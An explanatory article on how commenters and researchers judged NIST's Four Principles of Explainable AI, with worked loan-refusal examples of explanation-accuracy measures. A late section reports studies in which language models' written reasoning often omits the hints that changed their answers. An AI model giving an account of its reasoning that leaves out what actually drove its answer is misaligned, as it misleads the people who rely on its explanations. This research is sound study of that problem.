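# How researchers and practitioners judged NIST's Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence

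## What the four principles say and how the first readers judged them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does. This is needed because many systems, especially large neural networks, turn an input into an output through millions or billions of numerical steps, and nobody can tell why the system produced that output by looking at the numbers. When such a system helps decide who receives a loan or how long someone spends in prison, the person affected may want a reason, and so may a regulator. Some laws already require one. Researchers have built many tools that produce explanations, but they often disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

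In August 2020 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) and invited public comment. The draft proposed four properties that an explainable system should have. P. Jonathon Phillips, Carina Hahn, Peter Fontana, David Broniatowski and Mark Przybocki wrote it, and Amy Yates and Kristen Greene joined them for the final report of September 2021 (NISTIR 8312). The final *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) kept the four principles and their names but changed much of the wording. It is a research report and has no legal force.

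*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* presents the principles as a roadmap for future measurements, not as a test that a system could pass today. When NIST announced the draft report, Phillips said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

### The principles, applied to a refused loan

Phillips and colleagues give the decision to approve or deny a loan application as an example of an AI system's output. Suppose a bank's system has just denied an application.

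The Explanation principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. A line attached to the refusal, such as "debts too high for income", would satisfy it. So would documentation of how the bank built the system and what data went into it, which *Four Principles* counts as part of the "process". The principle sets no standard of quality, so a false reason would satisfy it, as would a page of coefficients that the applicant cannot follow.

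The Meaningful principle adds that an explanation's intended readers must be able to understand it. A developer looking for a fault may find a page of coefficients useful, but a loan applicant needs an explanation in plain words. NIST pointed out that she might want one even after her loan is approved, so that she can keep her credit in good order.

Suppose she reads "debts too high for income" and understands it, but the system actually turned her down because of her postcode. The explanation is present and clear, but it fails the Explanation Accuracy principle, which requires an explanation to correctly reflect why the system produced its output or how the system works. This is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision itself was correct. The bank might be right to refuse her because she would have defaulted, yet give a false reason, or it might turn away a reliable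 borrower and truthfully tell her why. Checking a stated reason against how a system really works is itself a hard problem.

The Knowledge Limits principle concerns cases in which the system should not have decided at all. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a classifier of bird species. It should decline to name a species when the picture shows an apple, which lies outside its domain, or a bird so blurred that the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. For the bank, the equivalents might be a company's application to a system built for private borrowers and a borderline application where the system has little confidence in either decision.

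A diagram in the final report has arrows from the Explanation principle to the other three. A system must first provide an explanation, and the other principles describe properties of that explanation. For example, a bank that gives no reason cannot give a clear or true one. Knowledge Limits fits this scheme least well because it also governs when a system answers, not just what it says about the answer.

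### The comment round

NIST accepted comments until 15 October 2020 and lists 54 submissions, 24 of them dated that day. The senders include defence researchers, campaign groups, academics and private individuals, but companies and their trade associations are prominent, among them Bank of America, the credit bureau TransUnion and the online lender Upstart. People chose to comment because they had products, clients or causes at stake, and they were judging a text, so a count of those for and against would mean little, and their arguments are more useful.

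The strongest rejection came on 18 August from Robert Hoffman of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a research institute in Florida. (A different Robert Hoffman, of the consultancy Accenture, wrote in October.) Hoffman (2020), in *NIST Draft on Explainability*, told NIST that each of the four principles "is a myth". On the strongest reading, this means the concepts themselves are faulty and rewording them would not help. Hoffman knows the field, and the final report cites a scale for rating explanations that he and colleagues devised. But his email is only a few lines long. It complains that the literature review is out of date "conceptually", that distinctions are weak and that research is missing, but it gives no examples and doesn't discuss any principle individually. He may have had good reasons, but because he did not give them, they can't be checked against either version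 of the report.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, was nearly as severe and far more specific (Rudin, 2020). She called the draft report "seriously problematic" because it starts from a black box, a model whose workings people cannot read, and then adds a tool to explain it. She would start from a model that people can read directly. For data made up of meaningful categories and quantities, such as most loan applications, she argued that complex models bring no advantage and that nobody should use one where a small decision tree would do. She also objected that the draft misrepresented her work as telling people to avoid neural networks for high-stakes decisions, and she supplied a corrected sentence. The final report includes that correction almost word for word: one should not assume "that interpretability must be sacrificed for state-of-the-art accuracy". It did not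 adopt her larger request, that readable models be the default. Phillips and colleagues describe the disagreement over whether readable models are less accurate without settling it.

Some readers thought the draft report was a sound or useful start but wanted it to be more precise and practical. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, sent the most detailed response of this kind. In *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, Hadjimichael (2020) found the draft "a solid and interesting foundation" but asked what most of the terms meant, including whether "evidence", "support" and "reasoning" were three things or one. He proposed that an explanation is meaningful if and only if it lets the intended user, given enough background, decide whether to trust the system. He also wanted guidance for each sector, since a commander has time to study the reasons behind an AI-generated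 mission plan, whereas there may be nobody to receive an explanation from a drone in combat.

At the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), Haga and Vickers (2020) could not tell whether the draft report was meant to help people check their own systems or to give researchers a shared vocabulary, which would need different documents. They thought the word "meaningful" so loaded that readers would interpret it inconsistently, and preferred "user understanding". They also objected that the draft defined "output" as the result of a query, which suits a loan decision but not a self-driving car that works its wipers, follows a route and warns of hazards. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020) (CDT), a civil liberties group, generally agreed with the principles, but asked NIST to say how it expected anyone to use them and suggested trying them out on government agencies' AI systems.

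The final text meets only some of these requests. It gives working definitions of explanation, output and process, and now allows an output to be an action, using automated driving as an example. A new sentence applies the principles to the full range of AI techniques, as long as the system produces explanations. But the text still groups "evidence, support, or reasoning" in one phrase, keeps the principles' terse names, and offers no guidance by sector. On CDT's question about use, Phillips and colleagues if anything moved away from the request by adding that the principles "do not pertain to the system's usage during deployment".

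The Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2020), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, was broadly supportive. It considered Knowledge Limits perhaps the most important of the four principles, although Hadjimichael doubted that it was needed. FLI's main request was for information about training data. For example, if a classifier's training photographs show cardinals only in summer and a similar species only in winter, it may mislabel a cardinal in the snow, and a person who knows about the photographs can see why.

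Some companies also responded favorably. Microsoft (2020) welcomed NIST's attention to the subject and linked understandable systems to transparency. In *IBM Response to Draft NISTIR 8312*, Montgomery and Rossi commended the work and asked for a simpler division of audiences into providers, owners and users. Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall (2020) wrote *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper* for bnh.ai, a firm that combines legal and technical advice on AI. They were impressed by the range of scientific perspectives, but reported that major lenders badly wanted official guidance on measuring explanation accuracy. Lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on a technique that regulators would then reject. The final report surveys such measurements but doesn't recommend a method.

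### Whether every system needs an explanation

Google (2020) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) also praised the draft report but objected to its reach. Google thought the authors had tacitly assumed that every AI system must be explainable and that every explanation must satisfy all four principles at once. Its counterexample was a film recommendation, where a viewer who dislikes the suggestion scrolls on and doesn't need a reason. Google accepted that a system that reviews loan applications may need to follow the principles closely. It therefore wanted NIST to apply them in proportion to risk, especially because explanations can expose trade secrets or private data, help people game a system that protects the public, or push a developer towards a simpler and less accurate model.

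The draft report's Explanation principle "obligates" AI systems to supply reasons. The Chamber, a business lobby, thought the word might be right for an employment decision but too strong as a general rule, since in many markets competition can show whether customers want explanations.

Commercial interest does not explain all of this. Hadjimichael noted that millions of people trust map route planners that explain nothing, and that a system may not need to explain itself if errors do little harm and tests have validated the model. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to NIST on Explainable AI* (2020) said that accuracy and reliability would likely matter more to users' trust than explainability. The companies had not misread the text, either. Nextgov, which had no stake in the matter, described the first principle in *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020)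 as a demand that AI systems "should deliver accompanying evidence or reasons for all their outputs".

CDT, by contrast, wanted government systems to meet the highest standard of explainability regardless of what the law requires, because cutting someone's benefits engages the constitutional right to due process. The two sides still overlap on high-stakes decisions. Google concedes that loans call for explanation and the Chamber concedes the same for hiring, while CDT's examples are hiring tools and public benefits, not film recommendations. It is still unclear who should decide about the cases in between. The Chamber would leave that to the market, which seems a weak answer when the person affected is not the customer, as when software chosen by a bank refuses an applicant a loan.

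The final report accepts the main criticism, acknowledging that "not all AI systems may require explanations" and proposing the principles for systems "intended or required to be explainable". It also drops the verb "obligates" from its description of the Explanation principle. These changes address the complaint about films, but they don't provide the scale of risk that Google and IBM had asked for. The principles now apply to a system only if its builder intends it to be explainable or an outside requirement demands it. US credit law sets such a requirement in the case of the refused applicant because, as Burt and Hall explained, lenders must already send notices of adverse decisions, which also give consumers a basis for appeal. Where no such requirement applies, a builder can avoid the principles by not intending the system to be explainable.

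A new section on risk management covers risks that explanations themselves create, such as the exposure of proprietary details, which Google and the Chamber had also raised, so it does not fill this gap. The final report is unclear about whether an explainable system must satisfy all four principles. Its conclusion states that the principles derive their strength when a system follows all of them, but also that practical needs will influence how people address or dismiss them.

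### What changed between the draft and the final report

ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020) reprinted the draft report's definitions. Each definition differs from the final version by a few words.

| Principle | Draft report, August 2020 | Final report, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "all outputs" | "outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | "individual users" | "intended consumer(s)" |
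| Explanation Accuracy | "the system's process for generating the output" | "the reason for generating the output", or the system's process, or both |
| Knowledge Limits | designed conditions "or when" confidence suffices | designed conditions "and when" confidence suffices |

Several of these changes match comments, though the comments may not have caused them. Phillips and colleagues thank everyone who wrote in, but they also drew on a public workshop and do not say who prompted which change.

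The change from "all outputs" to "outputs and/or processes" matches Google's request to separate explanations from outputs. Google had argued that a general account of a system, such as a model card (a short document on a model's design, uses and limits), can sometimes inform people better than a reason for one result. The change also fits FLI's request, since the new definition of "process" covers data used for development. David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, had asked why the draft report omitted the guidance on explaining AI decisions that he co-wrote with Britain's Information Commissioner's Office. The final report cites that guidance, including in its definition of "process".

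The final wording requires less of the bank's system in the refused applicant's case. The draft required the system to give a reason for every output, including her refusal, but under the final wording general documentation alone could satisfy the Explanation principle.

The phrase "intended consumer(s)" is close to Hadjimichael's suggestion of "intended users", and it eases the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's concern that developers cannot tailor explanations to each person's knowledge and experience. It also leaves more to the judgment of whoever chooses the intended consumers.

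The comments from MITRE, IDA, CDT, FLI and the Chamber all discuss Knowledge Limits, but none of them asked NIST to change "or" to "and" in that principle. Under the "or" wording, a lending system could decide any loan of the kind it was designed for, even when it was unsure, and any other loan if it was confident. The final wording requires both the right kind of loan and sufficient confidence. NIST seems to have meant this from the start, judging by a caveat that Nextgov relayed in 2020 that a system with insufficient confidence in a decision should not supply one, so the change appears to correct a drafting error.

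The last substantial change was to the draft report's five types of explanation: user benefit, societal acceptance, regulation and compliance, system development, and owner benefit. The Chamber said that these were reasons for wanting an explanation. Burt and Hall said much the same, and asked how anyone could assign a technique to one type when it seemed to fit all five. In the final report, Phillips and colleagues replaced the list with two properties, purpose and style. Purpose is why someone asks for the explanation. Style is how it is delivered, including its level of detail, its format and how far the person can question the system. For example, the applicant and the bank's regulator have different purposes, and a one-line notice differs in style from a full technical report. The final report's abstract still refers to "five categories of explanation" and to explanations that "individual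 users" can understand.

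## Whether an explanation can be checked against a system's real reasoning

Checking whether an explanation satisfies the Explanation Accuracy principle requires comparing it with the system's actual reasons, which nobody can observe directly. Several people who commented on the draft report in 2020 doubted that anyone could make this comparison, or that an explanation that passed it would be useful.

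### Three objections to the draft report

Haga and Vickers, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote that researchers still struggle to infer explanations even from carefully controlled experiments. They added that in a model with only a few inputs, the apparent importance of each input can change as the correlations between inputs change. If income and house value rise and fall together among a bank's customers, a model could rely on either and make nearly the same decisions, and an analyst working from those decisions could credit either. Haga and Vickers asked NIST what research would make explanation accuracy a useful measure. The final report's survey of accuracy measures does not discuss correlated inputs.

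Google objected to the draft report's requirement that an explanation reflect the system's process, using GPT-3 as its example. GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion weights, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. A literal account of how those weights interact would be incomprehensible to a person and would take too much computation to produce for every output. A useful explanation would have to simplify, and someone reading the principle literally might then reject it. The final wording, which accepts the reason for an output instead of the process, meets part of this objection, but someone still has to judge whether a one-line reason fairly summarizes what the model did.

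Practitioners commonly use a second algorithm to explain a neural network. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that this algorithm will behave differently from the network in some contexts, and asked NIST to discuss whether there are practical thresholds for accuracy. The final report sets none. A threshold might not have helped, because an explanation can mimic a system's predictions and still mislead people, as Phillips and colleagues acknowledge.

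### What the measures miss

Mimicry is what the simplest measure in the final report's survey rewards. An analyst builds a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original, and counts how often the two agree. For a system f that makes yes-or-no decisions and a surrogate g:

fidelity = (number of cases in which g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (total number of cases)

Suppose a bank's model uses only applicants' postcodes, and refuses everyone from one particular postcode. In the bank's data, everyone in that postcode has high debts and nobody else does. A surrogate that uses only debts therefore refuses exactly the same people as the model. Its fidelity is 100%, but it wrongly gives high debts as the reason for each refusal.

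Now leave A alone and set B for each applicant by tossing a coin.

| A (postcode) | B (debts) | Model | Surrogate | Agree? | Occurs in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approve | approve | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | approve | refuse | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | refuse | approve | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | refuse | refuse | yes | yes |

B now has an even chance of matching an applicant's postcode, whatever that postcode is, so agreement falls to 50%. A stricter fidelity threshold would not have caught the error, because if B had matched A in 97% of the original data, the surrogate would have scored 97% and still indicated the wrong cause.

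The coin toss shows that the surrogate's explanation is false by creating applicants who never occur in the data, such as people in the postcode with low debts. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) objects to such tests, on the principle that a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its data should not affect how we judge an explanation. Models can behave erratically on strange inputs, which gives the principle some support, but applying it here would discard the only evidence that separates the true explanation from the false one. An applicant who is thinking of paying off her debts needs to know how the bank would treat someone in her postcode with low debts.

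Other tests delete the inputs that an explanation identifies as important. Phillips and colleagues describe work by Samek and others, who removed the pixels rated most important from a picture a few at a time and measured how the classifier's score changed. A steep fall suggests that those pixels mattered, but it may only mean that the altered picture is unlike those the classifier was built for. Deletion can also miss real causes. If a bank refuses anyone who has either high debts or a recent default, and an applicant has both, deleting only one of those facts doesn't change the decision.

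Hooker and others deleted the pixels that an explanation had marked as important, retrained the system on the altered pictures, and then measured its accuracy. Retraining makes the system familiar with such pictures, but the test then examines a different system from the one that made the decision. A bank model retrained without postcodes would learn to use debts instead and lose no accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that postcodes had never mattered to the original model.

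Researchers can also randomise parts of the model and leave the input unchanged. Adebayo and others, and separately Sixt and others, tested saliency maps this way, which colour each pixel by its contribution to a decision. Sixt's group randomised some of a network's middle layers and compared the maps from before and after. If a map hardly changes when the network does, it cannot be a good account of what the network learned. The test catches some bad explanations, but passing it does not show that an explanation is good, because a map can change with the network and still highlight the wrong pixels.

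Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put the idea of changing inputs into a general formula, which the final report mentions but does not print. The explanation Φ gives each input an importance score. The evaluator subtracts some amount I from the input x, uses the scores to predict how far the output will move, and compares this with how far it does move:

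infidelity = E[ ( I·Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I·Φ is the change in each input times that input's score, added up over all inputs. E is the average over the changes the evaluator chooses to try, and a perfect result is zero.

For a refused applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, counting refusal as 1 and approval as 0, the false explanation gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. If the evaluator sets both facts to 0, the explanation correctly predicts a change of 1, so the error is 0. If the evaluator sets only B to 0, the explanation predicts a change, but the decision stays the same. If the evaluator sets only A to 0, the explanation predicts no change, but the decision changes. The squared error is 1 in each of these two cases. If the evaluator tries all three changes equally often, the false explanation has an infidelity of 2/3, and the true one has 0. But an evaluator who tried only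 the first change, the only one that produces an applicant found in the data, would give both explanations a perfect score.

The result therefore depends heavily on which changes the evaluator picks. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explanation methods are each the best possible for some choice of changes. This is useful for designing explanations, but it also means a developer could pick the test on which a favoured method scores best.

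*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity and two deletion measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when one removes the inputs that the explanation names, and sufficiency is how far it falls when one keeps only those inputs. For example, the bank that refuses people for either debts or defaults would refuse an applicant with both. An explanation that names only her debts does well on sufficiency, because debts alone would still get her refused, but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing them changes nothing.

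Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because an evaluator must first decide what an explanation means before testing it. If a lender tells a refused applicant "Your debts were high", this could mean that the refusal depended on the debts, or that the debts were enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can often guide the choice, and use the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants as an example. Under the official interpretation of the credit rules, the reasons given must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant both to discourage discrimination and to help people improve their applications. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed a method for choosing the reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues found that the setting justified some of the method's choices but did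 not settle others.

Their requirement comes from credit law rather than NIST, but the argument applies to both. It supports the final report's remark that accuracy metrics "may not be universal or absolute". It also implies that a lender cannot tell whether its explanations satisfy the Explanation Accuracy principle until someone has settled what they mean.

### Ways around the comparison

Rudin's readable models, which the final report calls self-interpretable, would avoid the problem. A small decision tree is its own explanation, so no one has to test whether a second model agrees with it. If the bank's tree splits applicants by postcode, anyone who reads the tree can see that. Phillips and colleagues summarise Rudin as arguing that high-stakes decisions should not rest on an opaque model unless someone can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate.

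Rudin's proposal answers the Center for Democracy & Technology's objection and much of Haga and Vickers's. Correlated inputs still cause some trouble, because a tree trained on a slightly different sample might split on debts instead of postcode. Each tree would correctly show how it reached its own decisions, but the bank couldn't learn from either one which fact really predicts default. The proposal helps less with Google's example, since nobody has a small decision tree that does what GPT-3 does.

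Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), by contrast, argued in *Comment Template for First Public Draft* that neural networks often outperform interpretable models and that the line between the two is blurred. GA2M, a type of model the draft report treated as interpretable, includes interactions between pairs of inputs that people find hard to understand. They also argued that Shapley values can explain an opaque model accurately. All three worked at Truera, which sold software for explaining models, so they had a stake in the answer. The final report keeps the draft's two broad categories, self-interpretable models and post-hoc explanations.

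The postcode example shows how far their claim about Shapley values holds. The method, which comes from game theory, starts from a reference case, such as an approved applicant with A = 0 and B = 0. It switches the facts one at a time to the refused applicant's values and averages the effect of each switch over every possible order. Switching A turns approval into refusal whichever fact is switched first, and switching B has no effect. The method therefore correctly gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0 without anyone having to examine the inside of the model.

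To get this result, however, the analyst had to run the model on a kind of applicant that never appears in the data. Another version of the method avoids such applicants by inferring the unknown fact from the known one. Because each fact implies the other in the data, this version attributes half of the decision to the debts, even though they played no part in it. Datta and colleagues did say that explanations should separate the features that drive a prediction from those merely associated with it. Their reply refutes the claim that accurate explanations of opaque models are impossible, but an analyst still has to choose the right version of the method, and measuring fidelity on the bank's data would not show which version is right.

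A third approach is to claim less about the system. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "if your debts had been £5,000 lower, we would have approved the loan". Wachter and others argued that such explanations are sufficient. These explanations need not reveal a system's inner workings, so a company can give them without exposing its intellectual property.

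The draft report reversed the position of Wachter and others. Hadjimichael pointed out that its summary seemed to be missing a "not", and should have said that, in their view, explanations do *not* need to meet the accuracy property. The final report repeats the mistake, so a reader would take these critics of the principle for supporters.

The disagreement may be smaller than either wording suggests. Anyone with access to the system can check a counterfactual by entering the altered application and looking at the decision. In the postcode example, "you would have been approved with lower debts" fails this check. A counterfactual that passes is true of the system's behaviour, and under the final wording it could arguably count as a correct reason even though it leaves out the process. However, Phillips and colleagues note that many different counterfactuals can hold for one decision, while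 an explanation often gives just one. A bank that refuses only people who have high debts *and* live in the postcode can truthfully tell an applicant that lower debts would have got her approved, without mentioning where she lives. Developers can also manipulate explanations deliberately to hide how a system behaves.

### Tests on models with known reasoning

Researchers can test explanation methods on models whose reasoning they already know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making such a model by compiling a simple program into a network's weights. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with one simple behaviour, and ran seven explanation methods on 1,000 test cases per network. When the network only added up weighted inputs, every method was almost exactly right. When some inputs could cancel the effect of others,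 the average squared error ranged from 0.055 for a method that samples Shapley values to 0.470 for KernelSHAP, a popular method that estimates the same values by fitting a linear surrogate.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A good explanation should place all the importance on that word. For the version of the model that responded most reliably, deleting words one at a time scored a perfect 1.000, sampled Shapley values scored 0.669, and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, scored 0.040. In a separate test, the error of a method called DeepLIFT fell from 62.9 to zero after the researchers traced the fault to the standard software library that implements it. A lender who had used the library in good faith could have sent out false reasons because of this programming mistake.

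In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) experimented on trained models to establish the true importance of each input. For tabular data, they lowered one input by one step out of 100 and recorded how far the output moved. They scored explanations by their similarity to these measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores varied widely across nine methods and three kinds of data.

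| Data | Best similarity | Worst similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Tables with three inputs | 0.980 (Gradient) | 0.560 (LIME) |
| Time series | 0.522 (RISE) | 0.007 (KernelSHAP) |
| Black-and-white images | 0.380 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) | 0.293 (LIME) |

The Gradient method may have scored best partly because it measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, which is nearly how the researchers defined the right answer for tables. Even with full control of the model, they had to decide what "importance" meant, as Shanklin and colleagues would predict. The low scores are harder to dismiss, and the final report names LIME and SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, among commonly used methods. Neither study discusses NIST's principles, but both bear on the dispute because they show that researchers can test explanation accuracy under laboratory conditions and that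 popular methods often fail.

### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can write their own explanations, and many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this reasoning reflects what led to the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model then switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Because the researchers control the hint, they know it caused the switch. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and others found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length often acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time.

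*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relays Zaman and Srivastava's reply that a model with a limited computing budget may leave out a hint because its written reasoning is incomplete, which is different from giving a false account. The distinction matters for diagnosing the fault, but the explanation would still fail NIST's principle. The final report allows simple explanations to leave out nuances, but a hint that changed the answer is too important to count as one.

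Other experiments alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that such tests have found unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models, and that models often keep generating text long after reaching an answer. It also cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Position* (2026) describes a kind of counterfactual test in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in the chain of thought and check whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies.

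In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) taught models to make choices using weights the researchers had set. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two products, such as condos or refrigerators, that differed in five attributes. They gave each character random weights for how much each attribute mattered. They then trained two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 of the characters' choices without showing the models the weights. They estimated the weights each model was actually using from 5,000 new choices, and asked it in separate conversations to report those weights.

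For GPT-4o, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Without the training, the same model's correlation was only 0.10, so the trained model could not have been guessing from common sense. After further training on accurate reports for half the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. The smaller model's results were similar.

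This weakens Google's objection to some extent. The researchers could check a five-number account of GPT-4o's decisions against what it did, without tracing its billions of weights. But this worked because the decisions roughly followed five numbers, and a language model's other decisions may not have such a short summary.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also raises the possibility that training taught the model a fact about its preferences, which it later retrieved without observing its own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility. If the retrieved fact were true, it would serve a loan applicant as well as any other true reason, but it could stop matching the model's decisions without anyone noticing.

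Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can decide competently for a long stretch of training while giving a poor account of how it decides. They trained a version of Qwen3, an open model, on similar choices and tested it at two points. At the first, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By the second, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

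Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the models for the difference between accurate and inaccurate reporting. They built 32 pairs of models, each with one that reported accurately and one that did not, and measured which internal components contributed to decisions and which to reports. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Like the other language-model studies, this one was not designed to test NIST's principle, but it comes closest to the comparison that the commenters of 2020 doubted anyone could make. It distinguishes reports that share a cause with the decision from those that do not, without relying on the report's content. So far it has done this only for preferences that the researchers had put into the models.

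## Why a meaningful explanation depends on its audience

A true explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. When NIST released the draft report, Phillips warned that an explanation good enough for an engineer might not work for someone with a different background, according to the news release that ComplexDiscovery reprinted.

A year earlier, Broniatowski, Caliskan and colleagues (2019) had given NIST an example in *Comments in response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology Request*. A company screens job applicants with a support vector machine, a model that treats each applicant as a point in a space of many dimensions and draws a boundary between past successes and past failures. The exact explanation for a rejection would be that the applicant's point lies on the wrong side of the boundary. An engineer might find this useful, but it would only confuse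 the applicant. Broniatowski and colleagues suggested telling her that she did not "make the cut" and comparing her with someone who would have barely made it, so that she could see what to improve.

Broniatowski went on to co-write the NIST report and also wrote *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021, NISTIR 8367). That report distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a model produced its output, from an interpretation, which tells a person what the output means for a decision. For example, a car's warning light may come on because its software has detected irregular fuel flow, but the driver mainly needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic.

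The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory in psychology. According to this theory, people store both the exact details of what they see and its gist, or bottom-line meaning, and usually base their decisions on the gist. People who are good with numbers, or who enjoy mental effort, tend to rely more on the details. But experts often rely on gist in their own field, so more detail is not always better for them. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability or explainability applies to everyone, but that there may be a measure for each intended audience, based on the skills and personality traits its members are expected to have.

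A bank's lending system would therefore have a separate score for each audience, and an average of the scores would not describe any one audience.

### What "meaningful" should mean

Haga and Vickers wanted to rename the principle "user understanding". They feared that ordinary readers would expect a "meaningful" explanation to be accurate as well, which NIST treats separately. They also noticed that, in the draft report, an explanation met the principle if it was understandable "and/or it is useful to complete a task". The final report requires only that the intended recipient understand the explanation, which matches the name Haga and Vickers proposed.

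Hadjimichael's definition of a meaningful explanation is based on whether the user can decide to trust the system. This suits a loan officer who can overrule the system, but it suits a refused applicant less well, because she cannot choose which system the bank uses and needs to know whether to appeal or what to change. NIST's final report did not adopt this definition.

Datta and colleagues wanted explanations to be sufficient as well as understandable. They thought people who receive an explanation should be able to reach the model's decision on their own. If a bank tells an applicant only "Debts too high for income", the applicant can't do this, because they don't know what level of debt would pass. "We refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income" would be sufficient if that were the bank's whole rule. The final report treats the ability to reach the model's decision as one way to measure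 understanding but does not require it.

Microsoft advised NIST to start by asking who needs to understand a system, what they want to know and why, but did not propose a definition. It pointed out that "user" could mean either the person who makes a decision with the system or the person affected by it. It also called universal metrics for explanation accuracy "impractical" because situations and people are so diverse. That reason applies at least as strongly to understanding.

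Phillips and colleagues reply in the final report that knowing the context helps measurement because it narrows what an explanation has to achieve. This seems right, but limited. Nobody can measure whether a refusal notice is understandable in general, but a bank could give the notice to 100 people without financial training and count how many can name a change that would get the applicant approved.

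The result would be weak evidence about regulators, however, or about whether the same people could spot grounds for an appeal. The final report also has no rule for choosing the audience or the pass mark, so a developer could pick an easy audience and a low mark. Microsoft and NIST therefore disagree less than they appear to, because a test for one audience and purpose is not a universal metric.

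Testing every combination of audience and purpose would be expensive. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) say that case-by-case testing is needed because there is no precise theory of how people interpret AI explanations. They propose a theory for saliency maps that would let researchers predict what people will conclude from a map, but written reasons for a loan refusal would need a separate theory.

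### How researchers measure understanding

The final report describes several ways to evaluate explanations. One is simulatability, in which people predict a model's output from its inputs, or how the output would change if an input changed. Another is to have people perform a task with and without explanations, as Lai and Tan did when they asked people to identify fake hotel reviews. Researchers can also ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation.

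These methods can give conflicting results, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see the model's arithmetic (a "clear" model), and others saw only a black box. All of them saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

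For a predicted price m, the researchers asked each participant to guess the prediction (g) before seeing it, and then to estimate the actual sale price (p):

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation from the model = |m − p|

If someone guesses that the model will predict $900,000 and it predicts $1 million, the simulation error is $100,000, the gap between the guess and the prediction. If that person then estimates a sale price of $950,000, the deviation is $50,000, the gap between the model's prediction and the person's estimate. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model.

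| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction | People with the clear two-fact model did best |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between the clear two-fact model and the eight-fact black box |
| Confidence that the model was right | 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the clear two-fact model than for the eight-fact black box |
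| Correcting a large overestimate | People with clear models did worse than people with black boxes |

The models priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because they added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bathrooms per bedroom. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave similar results, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

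In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with clear models then corrected the models' mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of clear models. Both results suggest that the visible arithmetic had distracted people from the odd floor plan.

The measures can therefore disagree. Someone who knows that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom can predict the model's price for the strange apartment without noticing that the price is absurd. A loan officer might correctly predict every refusal the model makes but overlook that one applicant's file lists somebody else's debts. People can also report more confidence in a model without relying on it more.

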